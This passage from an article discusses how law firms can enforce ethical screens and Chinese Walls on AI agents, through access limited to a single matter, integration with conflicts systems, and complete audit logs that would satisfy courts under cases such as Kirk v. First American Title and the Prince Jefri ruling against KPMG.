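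This is close to the need-to-know lists that Brewer and Nash rejected because a colleague might have to cover for a sick analyst. Law firms deal with that case outside the access system. Staff check for conflicts and ask lawyers what they have worked on before changing the lists, so a lawyer's past work still affects who gets access.

Fixed lists suit law firms better than the 1989 argument implies. A lawyer doesn't usually choose clients by opening files, so the firm loses little by assigning matters in advance. Confining an agent to one matter is also stricter than the read rule, which would let it combine Oil Company A's files with Bank A's. Because the session holds only one client's information, the agent can write to that client's files without breaking the write rule. As with memory confined to a project, this is less convenient for the lawyer, because the agent can't use a document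 from the client's previous matter unless somebody adds it to the current one.

An agent that inherits all of its user's permissions is much less safe than one limited to a single matter. If a partner may open 40 matters, the partner's agent can combine all 40 in one context, even if every document has the correct access list. Pereyra therefore advises law firms to ask vendors whether an agent's access covers a single matter or everything the user may open.

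A law firm could get closer to a Chinese Wall by connecting its access log to its conflicts system. When Ann's agent opened Oil Company A's bid, the conflicts system would remove her from Oil Company B's list before it processed another request. Harvey and Intapp describe information flowing the other way, from the conflicts system to the agent.

### What would the firm have to prove?

A client that objects to a screen may ask a court to disqualify the firm. Washington State's *Wash. R. Limi. Lic. Leg. Tech. Pro. Cond. LLLT RPC 1.10* shows the kind of evidence involved. It covers legal technicians, who have a limited licence to practise, and is adapted from the state's rule for lawyers. The firm provides an affidavit describing its screening procedures, and the former client can request updates showing that the firm has followed them. The former client can also ask a court to review the screen.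 Texas also requires notice to the former client, which allows the client to comment on how effective the screen is, according to the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026).

The State Bar of California's *New Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10* cites *Kirk v. First American Title*, a 2010 case about a lawyer who changed firms. The court held that a screen could save the new firm from disqualification only if the firm set it up in time and took measures to prevent disclosure. Statements that no information had passed weren't enough.

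English law puts a similar burden on accountants. In 1998, the House of Lords stopped KPMG from working on an investigation that might harm Prince Jefri of Brunei, a former client. The firm had to show no real risk that his confidential information would reach the investigating team. The court doubted that a wall set up for the occasion within one department would be enough, and preferred walls that were an established part of a firm's structure. Under that standard, a firm would have a very weak case if it relied on a prompt telling an agent to ignore certain files.

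Applied to an agent, these tests call for several kinds of record:

| What the firm needs to show | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| The wall was in place in time | Dated settings from every connected system |
| The agent worked behind the wall | The user, matter, model version and start time of each session |
| The agent didn't open walled files | Every request to the gate, including those it refused |
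| Walled information didn't arrive another way | The source of everything in each context, including notes and cached results |
| Nothing spread from a faulty session | Every document, note and message the session produced |

Pereyra similarly wants firms to log every retrieval, context and session. Intapp warns that existing tools may not record all of this, because if an agent follows a screen without logging it, there is no evidence that the screen worked.

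A log can't prove that an agent never saw a document unless the log is complete. Records can go missing, as they did in Jing's experiment, and a missing record might be the one the former client is looking for. The firm therefore needs evidence, such as numbered entries and regular tests with planted documents, that all requests pass through the gate and that the log has no gaps. The session log also can't show what is in the model's weights, so the firm should record the data used in any fine-tuning.

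A log that kept a full copy of every context would put both oil companies' bids in one archive, and whoever audited it would cross the wall. The firm can instead keep the full text inside each matter and record only document numbers, labels and digests in the central log. If Oil Company A challenges the screen, the firm can search the log for A's documents without showing A the advice it gave to Oil Company B. Somebody would have to read the text to settle a dispute over paraphrased information, and the court could appoint an independent reviewer to do so.
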